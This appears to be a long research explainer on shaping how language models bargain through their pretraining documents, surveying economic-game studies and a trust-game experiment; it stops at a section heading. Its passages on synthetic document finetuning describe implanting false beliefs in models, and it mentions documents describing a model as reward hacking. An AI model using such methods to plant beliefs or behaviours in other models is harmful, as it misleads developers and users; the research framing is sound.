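# Changing how language models bargain by changing the documents they are pretrained on

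## What a bargaining default is and where training could change it

A bargaining default is what a language model demands, accepts and concedes in a negotiation when its instructions do not say how to bargain. Language models are the text-predicting systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and companies are starting to use them as agents that control a budget or approve refunds. If an owner tells such an agent only to get a good deal, the model's training determines what share it asks for, how quickly it concedes and when it walks away.

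Developers who want a model to bargain differently usually train it further after pretraining, with example negotiations or rewards for good outcomes. They could also intervene before that by changing the documents from which the model learns to predict text, repeating some, removing others, or writing new ones. It is an open question whether this would change the splits a model proposes or how fast it concedes. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a model on documents about negotiation and then measured either.

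Some projects have trained language models directly to negotiate. *AgreeMate* (Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally, 2024), a course project at the University of Maryland, trained a small Llama model on human dialogues about dividing a set of items. Later work, such as *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) and *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), trains a model to imitate example negotiations and then reinforces the moves that score well. All of this training happens after pretraining and uses examples of negotiation rather than writing about negotiation.

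*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an exception. In its game, one agent asks for money and another holds $100 with an instruction to keep as much as it can. The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant persuades someone and almost never turns down a request. As the holder, the model then gave away 84% of the money, up from 12%. So a model can learn a habit of conceding from text that contains no lesson about holding money. But the dialogues were in the assistant's own voice, and the team did not train on a comparison corpus that included refusals. Because the holder was told to keep the money, the result also reflects how well the model follows instructions, which is not quite the same as its default.

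The case for using documents therefore has to rest on related experiments. In the closest one, reported in *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026), descriptions of chatbot users as helpful or exploitative changed how much money a model entrusted to another player.

### Two fair rules and no deal

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several efficient, stable outcomes over which the parties have conflicting preferences. Both parties want a deal, but they disagree about which one. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain from a change without somebody else losing.

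Suppose agents A and B can divide 100 between them if they agree on the split. If they don't agree, A gets 20, perhaps because another buyer is waiting, and B gets 0. These fallback payoffs are their disagreement points. A deal is worth 80 more to the pair than no deal, and they only have to decide how to divide the 100.

One obvious rule is to split the 100 equally. The mathematician John Nash proposed another in 1950, which is to maximise the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement points. If A receives *a* and B receives *b*, and their disagreement points are *p* and *q*, that product is (*a* − *p*) × (*b* − *q*). Here *p* is 20, *q* is 0 and *b* is 100 − *a*, so the product is (*a* − 20) × (100 − *a*). This expands to −*a*² + 120*a* − 2,000, which peaks at *a* = 60.

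| Outcome | A receives | B receives | Product of gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 30 × 50 = 1,500 |
| Nash solution | 60 | 40 | 40 × 40 = 1,600 |
| No deal | 20 | 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 |

There is a reasonable argument for each rule. The equal split treats the two agents alike and ignores what either could get elsewhere. The Nash solution gives A more because A can get 20 without a deal. If A insists on the Nash solution and B on the equal split, A demands 60 and B demands 50. The demands total 110, so the deal fails. A leaves with 20 and B with nothing, although either rule would have given A at least 50 and B at least 40.

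Neither agent is greedy or confused, and telling both to "be fair" wouldn't help, because the instruction leaves open whether outside options count. Other well-known rules don't settle the split either. The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller of the two gains, which gives 60/40 if the agents subtract their disagreement points and 50/50 if they don't. The utilitarian rule maximises the total, which is 100 for every split, so it gives no reason to prefer one split over another.

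Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when developers have separately trained agents on inconsistent rules of this kind. They tested this with small game-playing programs, not language models. In one game, the players earn 4 and 1 if both choose one option, 2 and 2 if both choose the other, and nothing if their choices differ. A rule that maximises the total payoff favours 4 and 1, while a rule that protects the worse-off player favours 2 and 2. Separately trained agents that followed the same rule did slightly worse than agents trained as a pair, and those that followed different rules did much worse. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated. Unlike most real negotiators, the agents knew each other's payoffs in full, so missing information cannot explain the failures.

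A shared default would remove this obstacle. If A and B both count outside options, or both ignore them, their demands add up to 100. Which rule they share hardly affects whether they reach a deal, but B gets 10 more under the equal split.

Training a model to demand more makes clashes more likely, while training it to demand less leaves it open to exploitation. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example of such a clash, in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can check what the other has done. The agenda prefers changes that leave demands alone and make failed bargaining less harmful, such as an agreement to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. One simple step it suggests for AI companies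 is to add good documents about such arrangements to training data.

### The measurable parts of a default

An experimenter has to study a model's bargaining rule through its behaviour, because the rule is not observable in the weights. Four quantities describe most of that behaviour: the opening demand, the concession rate, the lowest accepted offer and the agreement rate.

The opening demand is the share a party asks for first. The simplest tests involve no haggling. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, and then neither gets anything. A model that offers more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game is probably allowing for a possible refusal, so running both helps separate generosity from caution.

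The lowest accepted offer is the least a model will take as the responder in the ultimatum game. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that asks the model to name the smallest part of $100 it would accept. Any lower offer leaves both players with nothing. If A in the example above were purely self-interested, it would accept anything over 20. If A turns down 45, it is applying some standard of fairness or trying to get more later.

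Small changes to the rules alter what this number means. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) used a version in which only the player who refuses loses their share, because they found it hard to write convincing stories in which the proposer also lost theirs. Refusing then cannot punish the proposer, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of the standard game.

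The concession rate is the share of its opening demand that a party gives up per round. If A opens at 80 and stands at 60 four rounds later, it has conceded 25% of its opening demand, or 6.25% per round. Chatterjee and colleagues instead add up the absolute size of every price change and divide by the number of turns. This tracks movement more than concession, because a negotiator who backs away from a deal scores the same as one who moves towards it by the same amount.

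The agreement rate is the number of deals divided by the number of negotiations. It needs to be reported with the other three measures because a party can look very successful on the deals it closes while failing to close many others.

Human data show that some of these parts can change while others stay the same. In *Language of Bargaining*, Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023) had people bargain over a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller, with no bonus for either if they failed to agree. Some pairs could only exchange written numbers, and others talked over an audio call. The average price was almost identical, $229,900 with numbers and $229,800 with talk, very close to an even split of the $10,000 between the two valuations. But 97.2% of the talking pairs reached a deal, compared with 90.0% of the others. The talking pairs also needed about six new offers instead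 of eighteen, and their prices varied about a third as much. The average split alone would have shown no effect, and it could easily miss similar changes in a model after training on new documents.

All four numbers can also fail to distinguish willingness to compromise from merely asking for less. A developer could soften A, which currently insists on 60, by training it to demand 50 from everyone, or by training it to open at 60 and move to 50 when B makes a case for the equal split. Both versions reach a 50/50 deal with a B who holds out for 50. With a B who would accept 40, the version that always asks for 50 gives up 10 for nothing, while the flexible version gets 60.

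Stastny and colleagues built flexible agents, which they call norm-adaptive. Each agent has a set of acceptable rules. When its partner departs from the expected play, the agent first checks whether the partner is following a different rule from the set, and if so, it redraws its own rule from the set. It punishes only behaviour that no acceptable rule explains. In the experiments, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common. The drawback of this flexibility is that an agent that accepts two rules ends up following its partner's preferred rule whenever the partner accepts only that one. This is still a more limited weakness than asking for less across the board, because a partner who demands 70 on no principle gets nothing extra.

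A test of any training method should pair the model with some partners who have a reasonable argument and some who have none. If the model concedes equally to both, training has made it more willing to concede but no better at compromise.

### The training stages and the three levers

Developers train a language model in stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of each stage for a research model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model is small by commercial standards, but the order of the stages is typical.

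Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text, in this case 500 billion tokens from the web. Midtraining followed, with 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, including a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. These two stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and has no settled role as an assistant.

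Post-training gives the model its role. The team used supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million example conversations, then trained the model on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Commercial developers also use reinforcement learning, which scores what the model does and strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The fine-tuning conversations came to about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of what the model had been trained on by then. That ratio is one reason to suspect that habits from the earlier stages might survive, but it is weak evidence because post-training is meant to shape behaviour, unlike most web text.

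A developer can also resume next-token training on chosen documents after the base model is finished. This is called continued pretraining, and it lets researchers who can't afford a full pretraining run test how documents affect a model.

Three levers act on these stages. The first, upweighting, makes chosen documents a larger share of the training tokens by repeating them or adding more of the same kind. For negotiation, these documents might be textbook chapters, mediation transcripts or records of settled disputes. Upweighting works at any stage where the model trains on documents, and a given number of tokens makes up a larger share of a shorter stage.

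Filtering removes documents, such as forum threads that recommend lying about one's best alternative offer. It is most useful from the start of training, because a filter at midtraining only prevents further exposure to something the model has already read. Filtering one subject can also slightly upweight every other. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to remove text about AI systems, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and they filled the gap with repeats of the remaining data to keep the total at 500 billion tokens.

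Synthetic documents are texts that a language model writes for use in training. Developers can use them to add material that is scarce on the web, such as news reports and case studies in which AI negotiators routinely take outside options into account. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion synthetic tokens to pretraining and 500 million to midtraining, roughly 1% of the training data at each stage. Their documents were about how AI systems behave in high-stakes situations, not about bargaining.

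### Why a description can change behaviour

Pretraining a model on documents about bargaining may not change how it bargains. An article about fair division is not an example of an assistant dividing anything, so a model that learns to predict the article might only get better at producing similar articles.

Models can act on statements they have met only in training, with no reminder in the prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context learning or out-of-context reasoning. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested this with documents about reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task while violating its intent. It trained one model on documents that described Claude as often reward hacking, and another on documents that described Claude as never doing so. Neither set contained demonstrations, so imitation of examples could not explain any difference in behaviour between the two models.

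Documents that describe bargaining could change how a model bargains in at least two ways. Documents about other people might change how the model predicts a counterpart will act. If most sellers refuse offers of less than half, for example, demanding 60% looks risky. Documents about AI systems might instead change how the model predicts an assistant will act, and it then acts that way when it is the assistant. Both could produce the same 50/50 split, but they would probably lead to different behavior when the counterpart changes, since predictions about human sellers may not apply to another AI.

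The standard method for planting such descriptions is synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes many documents that refer to a claim, and the target model then trains on them as if they were more pretraining data. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it systematically, building on a procedure from two earlier alignment studies.

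Most of the work is in writing the documents. The researchers start with a long description of a world in which the claim is true and reduce it to a list of key facts. For each fact, a model lists the kinds of document that might mention it, turns each kind into specific ideas, writes several documents per idea, and then criticises and revises them. The main experiments trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents. The team first reported that the revision step helped a lot, but then found that a bug had spoiled the unrevised drafts and corrected the result to a modest benefit.

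Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with it across a wide range of contexts. By that standard, the trained models believed most of the false claims, including invented versions of real news events, but not the most outlandish ones. One borderline case involved documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The trained model used the cubic law to solve a physics problem, but picked the true law when shown both and asked which was more likely. In a follow-up, *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues found that the method often, but not always, implants genuine beliefs.

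A bargaining norm may be easier to teach a model than a false law of physics, since "outside options should count" contradicts nothing the model has already learned. But a norm can affect what a model recommends without affecting what it does. A model might recommend a 60/40 split when asked what is fair, yet open by asking for 80% when it is the seller.

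## How language models divide and concede before any intervention

Many language models offer about half when they divide money in a single step. Their behaviour varies much more when they reason before answering or haggle over several rounds, and the wording of the prompt can change it too. These habits are the baseline for any document intervention, so a developer needs to know how stable they are and which training stage produced them.

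### Offers and refusals in one step

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran the dictator game on models from four developers, giving each model 100 points to divide. For each developer, they compared direct answers with answers from a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. They ran every condition 100 times.

| Models | Average given, direct answer | Average given, with reasoning |
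| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6 | 42.0 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47.3 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 48.8 | 27.6 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 41.0 | 32.1 |

GPT-4o gave exactly half in 99% of trials, while o1 gave nothing in 16%. Three of the four comparisons are between separately trained models, so differences in training could explain the gap. The fourth compares a single Claude model with extended thinking on and off, so training differences can't explain why it gave 41 points in one mode and 32 in the other. A developer who tested a document intervention in only one mode would learn about only one of these defaults.

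Reasoning had a less consistent effect on refusals. In the ultimatum game, Li and Shirado asked each model for the smallest offer it would accept out of 100. GPT-4o's average was 10.0 and o1's was 6.8, a difference that could be chance. With reasoning, Gemini's average fell from 9.2 to 7.6, but DeepSeek's rose from 10.0 to 21.9 and Claude's also rose. GPT-4o gives away half when it divides the money, yet would accept as little as a tenth when another player does. If it were applying a norm of equal division, it would presumably do so in both roles.

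Small open models vary more. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) measured the ultimatum offers of twelve such models. Seven offered between 47% and 51%, three offered only 20% to 22%, and Qwen2.5-7B offered 60%. Qwen2.5-14B matched the human average of 40%. Offers also did not follow model size within a family. The four Qwen3 models, from largest to smallest, offered 49%, 50%, 22% and 50%.

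Bin Tareaf also tested whether models take account of a disagreement point. Responders faced a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points, first under the normal rules and then in a version where refusing earned them 40 points. In the second version, a responder maximizes its points by refusing any offer below 40. Only R1-Distill, the one reasoning-trained model tested, did this reliably. Qwen2.5-14B lowered its cut-off from 33 to 10 when it should have raised it. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which Bin Tareaf interprets as a remembered human threshold of about a third.

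These failures matter for teaching the Nash solution, which gives more to the party with the better outside option. Documents can describe that rule as normal, but a model that ignores a stated payoff of 40 can't apply it. The models were small, and the Qwen3 models had reasoning switched off, so larger models may well do better. An experimenter should still check that a model can use stated payoffs before concluding that documents failed to instil a norm.

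### Openings and concessions over several rounds

Haggling reveals differences that one-step games don't. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had models bargain as buyer and seller over order size and total payment. The parties alternated offers for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played against copies of themselves, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. They agreed 98.9% of the time, after about three rounds on average.

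The buyer's share of the surplus varied by developer. It was 38% to 42% with OpenAI's models, 44% to 54% with Google's, and 53% to 91% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The spread within Qwen is wider than the average gap between developers, so knowing the developer gives only a rough idea of how a model will divide the surplus.

The models responded to bargaining power, but less than theory predicts. Each side had a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies its payoff for every round of delay. An impatient party loses more by waiting, so it should settle for less. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the surplus, but it got 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 71% instead of the predicted 91% or so. All nine models divided the surplus more evenly than theory predicts.

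A model's share against a copy of itself can be misleading, because it combines the model's habits in two roles. Qwen3-Max got 91% of the surplus as a buyer facing its own copy, but much of that apparently came from facing a soft seller, since it kept only 27% when it sold to the leading OpenAI and Google models. Gemini 3 Pro divided the surplus almost evenly with itself, yet took 67% as a buyer from the other two companies' models. It opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus, a tactic that presumably cancels out when both sides use it. So to find out whether documents changed a model's concessions, an experimenter should test it in both roles and against partners that haven't had the same training.

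Results cover a similar range when models buy from suppliers. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran a simulated business for a year and bargained over supply prices. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the most of each bargaining range, 81%, and Kimi K2.6 the least, 60%. Accepting the supplier's first quote would have scored 50%. Averaged over all models, results differed by only 5 points between the six types of supplier behaviour, compared with about 20 points between models, though some models rose or fell many places in the ranking from one supplier type to another. The agreement rate did not distinguish the models, since only 73 of 12,060 completed sessions with honest suppliers ended without a deal.

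The newest models with published bargaining results appear to be Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) used them as reference sellers in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, a study of models trained to negotiate. Sellers negotiated contracts with seven to ten terms, scoring 0 for the worst possible contract, 1 for the best and −0.3 for no deal. Over 1,152 negotiations each, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.515 and GPT-5.6-Terra 0.504. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model without negotiation training, small enough to run on a single machine, scored 0.525. On this evidence, newer and larger models don't automatically claim more. Both sides can gain by trading terms they value differently, so a score near 0.5 doesn't mean an equal split.

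Before any negotiation training, the Gemma sellers named a specific term in their first turn in only 0.4% to 26% of negotiations, depending on the model's size. This is partly because the prompt had asked them to begin conversationally. A concession rate calculated from the first message would be meaningless for most of these negotiations, so an experimenter would have to calculate it from the first concrete offer.

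### How much the prompt changes

No prompt is completely neutral. Liang and Xu told both agents the two discount factors. Everything the experiment varied explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and the discount factors accounted for 90% of that explained part. Individual negotiations therefore still differed a great deal under the same conditions. When the agents could exchange only numerical offers, the buyer's share with GPT-5-mini rose from 42% to 51%, while results with two of Google's models shifted in the seller's favour.

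The language of a negotiation can change how a model concedes. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), buyers made almost identical opening offers in English and Korean, but in Korean, buyers then conceded a little less and sellers conceded much more. On a normalised scale where lower prices favour the buyer, deals averaged 0.513 in English and 0.263 in Korean. The language also affected which negotiations reached a deal, so the price gap is less informative here than the difference in concessions. A developer who trained a model on English documents could miss a large change in concessions by checking only the opening offers, and a change seen in English might not carry over to Korean.

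When Bin Tareaf presented the same content in a different layout or style, the average ultimatum offers of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B changed by nearly half of the total, while those of three older Qwen models stayed the same. Each variation had only two batches of 50 games, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain. Still, Qwen3-8B is the model that Sadab and colleagues trained on persuasion dialogues, and its 22% offer in the standard prompt may be little help in predicting its offers under other wordings. A comparison before and after document training needs to use the same large set of wordings both times.

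### Differences between developers

The broadest comparison of developers concerns cooperation more than bargaining. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models performed similarly in games of coordination and competition. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso reports that a model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

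The two ends of that range come from different tests. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other and fixed strategies such as always defecting. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after its partner had defected, so its overall rate depends heavily on its opponents. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time even after its partner had cooperated, so its rate does not depend heavily on its opponents. A fairer comparison would probably still show a large difference between the two models, but the exact size might change.

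Affonso attributes the models' shared competence to pretraining and their differences in cooperation mainly to each company's post-training. That is plausible, but comparing finished models can't establish it, because developers also choose different pretraining data, filter it differently and add different synthetic text. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. These changes don't separate the causes either, because new generations usually bring new data along with new post-training.

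Instruction tuning doesn't push every model the same way. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Tuning made Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen more willing to allow personal preferences, while it made DeepSeek and Mistral more inclined to follow the norm. The tuned models were made with different methods and data, so the result shows that post-training can produce differences between developers' models, but it doesn't rule out a role for pretraining data.

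Cooperation rates are also a poor substitute for bargaining measurements. Affonso included the Nash demand game, in which two players simultaneously name a share and get nothing if their demands exceed the total. When models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% and were unrelated to how cooperative they were in other games. Documents that made a model more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma could therefore leave its demands unchanged. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game and demanded only 32% to 41% in the demand game. Two players who each demand 41% leave 18% of the total unclaimed.

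### Base models and post-trained models

Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version more directly separates the effects of pretraining and post-training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 such pairs from 23 model families to see which version better predicts 10,050 human decisions in games.

Of those decisions, 1,788 came from an alternating-offers game in which two players, Alice and Bob, take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money and can send messages with their offers. The sum loses value each round, which the instructions called inflation, and both players get nothing if they run out of rounds. Another 1,182 decisions came from a price negotiation in which the players could also leave for an outside option. The rest came from a persuasion game and repeated matrix games, including the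 prisoner's dilemma. The people in the bargaining and negotiation games were playing against language models, but the researchers hadn't told them so.

Shapira and colleagues had the models predict human decisions instead of playing the games themselves. For each decision, they gave a model the rules and the history up to that point, followed by an unfinished line that called for a decision, and read off the probabilities it assigned to the possible next words. If "accept" had a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.3, the predicted chance of acceptance was 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 67%. They correlated these predictions with people's actual decisions, and the version with the higher correlation won the pair. They left out pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words, or in which both models predicted poorly.

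Base models won the comparison with their post-trained versions 75 to 4 in bargaining, 25 to 1 in negotiation, and 213 to 22 over all four kinds of game. Prompt format doesn't explain the result, because base models still won about five to one when both versions received the same plain text, and also when both received the chat format that only the post-trained version had learned. Instructions to answer as a selfish or fair-minded person made little difference. The base models' advantage in bargaining was larger for bigger models.

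The result reversed when there was no history to learn from. Post-trained models beat base models 61 to 32 in the first round of the bargaining game and 39 to 33 in the first round of negotiation. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining and 56 to 1 in negotiation. Post-trained models also won 57 to 14 on one-shot matrix games and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. In the one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing only their own choice.

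Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models predict what people approve of rather than what they do. People bluff, retaliate and hold grudges as a negotiation goes on, and base models anticipate this better than post-trained models. Post-training probably didn't just damage the models' knowledge, because then they should have done worse on the one-shot games too. The researchers also mention another possible reason for the reversal. One-shot games are common in textbooks, so post-training might reinforce textbook answers in particular.

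These results don't measure the models' own offers or concessions. A model could correctly predict that people refuse 20% and still offer 20%, or offer 50% for some other reason. The decisions were also choices between accepting and refusing, so the study doesn't show how much either version would demand. It does suggest that post-training affects one way pretraining documents might change how a model bargains, since a model that mispredicts its counterpart will misjudge the risk of a high demand.

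*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured actual play, although in social dilemmas rather than bargaining. It tested seven model families at three stages: the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds. In one game, players could give up some of their own payoff to benefit others. When models could see forty past rounds of this game, base models gave about 54% of the time, fine-tuned models 13% to 16%, and the final versions 9% to 12%.

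The base models gave close to half the time, and at nearly the same rate whether each point given was worth 2.4 points to the others or only 1.1. That could be little more than guessing between two options, so the results don't show that post-training made a generous model selfish. Post-training also didn't reduce cooperation everywhere. In the traveller's dilemma, where both players do well if both claim a lot but each can gain by slightly undercutting the other, the post-trained models claimed more than the base models.

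The difference in how models use history is harder to attribute to guessing. When Liu and colleagues extended the visible record from two rounds to forty, average cooperation fell by 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points in models that had undergone supervised fine-tuning, and 11 points in the final versions. A model that reacts this strongly to its partner's record might also concede differently late in a negotiation, but nobody seems to have directly compared the concessions of base and post-trained versions.

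### What documents would have to move

Pretraining seems to give a model a repertoire of ways to bargain, and post-training changes how likely it is to use each one. Shapira and colleagues cite a formula that makes this precise for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. At the optimum, the probability of a response *x* is proportional to

π₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*) / β)

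where π₀(*x*) is its probability in the starting model, *r*(*x*) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Training therefore multiplies the starting odds between two responses by a factor that depends on the difference in their rewards.

In the earlier example, A has an outside option worth 20. Suppose the starting model proposes the equal split 80% of the time and the 60/40 Nash solution 20% of the time, and the reward for the equal split is higher by exactly β. Training multiplies the 4 to 1 odds in favor of the equal split by *e* (about 2.7), which makes them roughly 11 to 1, so the trained model proposes 60/40 only 8% of the time. If documents had first made the two proposals equally likely, the same training would leave 60/40 at 27%. But if the reward gap were three times as large, 60/40 would end up at 1% without the documents and 5% with them.

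So documents that change only the repertoire could matter a lot where post-training barely favours one split over another, but hardly at all where it strongly favours one. In the second case, the developer would also have to change the rewards or the fine-tuning examples. The formula is an idealisation, and it doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning, where Liu and colleagues found most of the change. An experimenter can tell which case applies by measuring the splits of both the base model and the finished assistant. If documents make 60/40 more common in the base model but not in the assistant, post-training is cancelling the effect. If neither model changes, the documents didn't alter the repertoire.

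## Documents about people that changed how a model trusts and shares

Kumar and colleagues tested whether descriptions of people can change how a model treats them. They trained copies of one model on documents about why people use AI assistants, then had the copies play games that involve trust and sharing. The training changed how much the copies gave and took, even though the documents weren't about dividing money. The changes were not always in the expected direction.

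### One scenario, four documents

An experiment like this needs sets of documents that differ in only one respect. If one set described helpful scientists and another described dishonest salespeople, any difference in the model's behaviour could come from the professions instead of the motives. To avoid this, Kumar and colleagues wrote four versions of every document.

They started with 1,675 combinations of a field, a role and a task, based on usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as a product manager who uses an assistant to draft a strategy document. A language model then checked whether someone could plausibly do each task for any of four motives: helping others (prosocial), exploiting others (antisocial), pursuing one's own legitimate goals (self-advancing) and just getting the task done (task-instrumental). This left 1,625 scenarios.

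Each scenario was the basis for about eight blueprints. A blueprint specifies the document's type, length, names, place and date, and whether the document reports the motive as a research finding or takes it for granted. The team added names to the blueprints after a pilot in which the writing model put the same invented person in more than half of the documents.

Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, turned each blueprint into an outline with one gap for the person's purpose. It then wrote the whole document four times, once for each motive, and revised each version. For the product manager, this produced four newspaper articles with the same byline and date. In the prosocial article, the manager wants to make the product usable by people with severe motor impairments. In the self-advancing one, the manager wants a stronger position in the company. In the task-instrumental one, the manager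 has a project milestone to meet. In the antisocial one, the manager wants to deceive executives into granting a bigger budget. Each article also reports that its manager's kind of motive is the most common reason people use AI assistants.

If one version failed the quality checks, the team discarded all four. This left each motive with 12,358 training documents and 650 for validation.

A developer could build negotiation documents in the same way. The blueprint would fix the buyer, the seller, the goods and each side's outside option, and the developer would fill the gap with the rule the two sides use to settle, such as the equal split or the Nash solution.

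The team trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on each set of documents, with three runs per motive. Each run covered its documents about three times. They repeated the experiment with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, another open model. Both models had already been post-trained for chat, so the experiment can't show whether the effects would survive if the models were trained on the documents before post-training.

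The training changed the models' stated views of people. The antisocial copies of Qwen endorsed the claim that most users are exploitative 97.8% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. On a five-point questionnaire, their scores for trust fell from 4.0 to 1.7 for people in general and from 3.7 to 1.0 for AI users. The copies' estimates of users' motives still differed after a message stating that their recent training had contained something false.

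### Sending money to strangers

In the trust game, the model starts with $10 and sends some of it to another player. The experimenter triples that amount, and the other player returns as much as they like. If the model sends $4, the other player receives $12. If they return $5, the model finishes with $11 and they keep $7. A model that sends *s* and gets back *r* finishes with 10 − *s* + *r*, so the model gains by sending money only if the other player returns more than a third of what they receive.

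*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) recommends this game for studying what models believe about others, because a model that sends money takes a risk on another agent rather than just reporting an attitude. Measured this way, GPT-4.1's expectations of others' trustworthiness were close to those of humans.

Kumar and colleagues asked each model how much it would expect back if it sent the full $10, and in a separate conversation they let it choose how much to send. When the model knew nothing about the other player's past behaviour, the prosocial copies expected more back than the antisocial copies. The gap was largest when the other player was an AI user, the group the documents described. The prosocial copies also sent more to unfamiliar people and AI users.

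However, both kinds of training made the model send more than the original. The original Qwen sent an unfamiliar person $1.54 on average, the antisocial copies sent $3.47, and the prosocial copies sent even more. The original sent AI users $0.42, while the antisocial copies sent them $3.01, although their training had presented AI users as mostly exploitative.

The models' stated expectations make this result even odder. After sending a person $10, the original model expected $11.30 back, a profit, while the antisocial copies expected $9.73, a loss. A player who cared only about average earnings would send everything in the first case and nothing in the second. Risk aversion could explain why the original held back, but not why the antisocial copies sent more than it did. The amount these models send is therefore not a reliable measure of what they expect back.

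Comparing the prosocial and antisocial copies with each other is more informative than comparing either with the original, because both had the same amount of training on the same types of document. If the team had trained only the antisocial copies, they might have concluded that training on documents about exploitative people makes a model more trusting.

### The same record from a person and a device

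The team also showed the models a record of how the other player had behaved in ten exchanges with other people. The player had returned substantial amounts in the reciprocal record and very little in the exploitative one. In another version, a random device with the same record decided how much to return, and the other player still received the rest.

| Who decides the return, and their record | Original Qwen sends | Prosocial copies send | Antisocial copies send |
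| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person, reciprocal | $6.21 | $8.6 | $7.26 |
| AI user, reciprocal | $5.99 | $8.6 | $3.66 |
| Random device, reciprocal | $5.13 | $8.9 | $8.98 |
| Person, exploitative | $3.93 | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative | $3.64 | $5.4 | $7.19 |

When the partner had an exploitative record, the antisocial copies sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a device. They did risk money on the device, so their distrust was specific to people. Sending the device $7.19 was still a poor choice, because it had also returned very little and the copies would probably have lost most of the money.

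The prosocial copies have a different problem. They sent nothing to a person who had exploited others three times but $4.3 to one who had done so ten times, even though more evidence of exploitation should not have raised the amount. The original model sent almost as much after ten exploitative exchanges, which was more than it sent to a stranger with no record, so the prosocial documents probably didn't create this weakness. A negotiator with the same habit would keep making concessions to someone who made none in return.

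The copies' actions also didn't follow from their expectations when the other player was an AI user with a record of reciprocating. Both sets of copies expected about $15 back from sending $10, but the prosocial copies sent more than twice as much as the antisocial ones.

In the team's version of the dictator game, the experimenter triples the gift and the recipient can't return anything. The original model gave nothing. The antisocial copies gave a person $3.02 on average and an AI user $0.87, while the prosocial copies gave AI users more. The reported error implies that one of the three training runs produced nearly all of the $0.87 average. Because no repayment is possible, expected returns can't explain the gifts, so the documents must have changed something else as well.

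### Sharing a fishery

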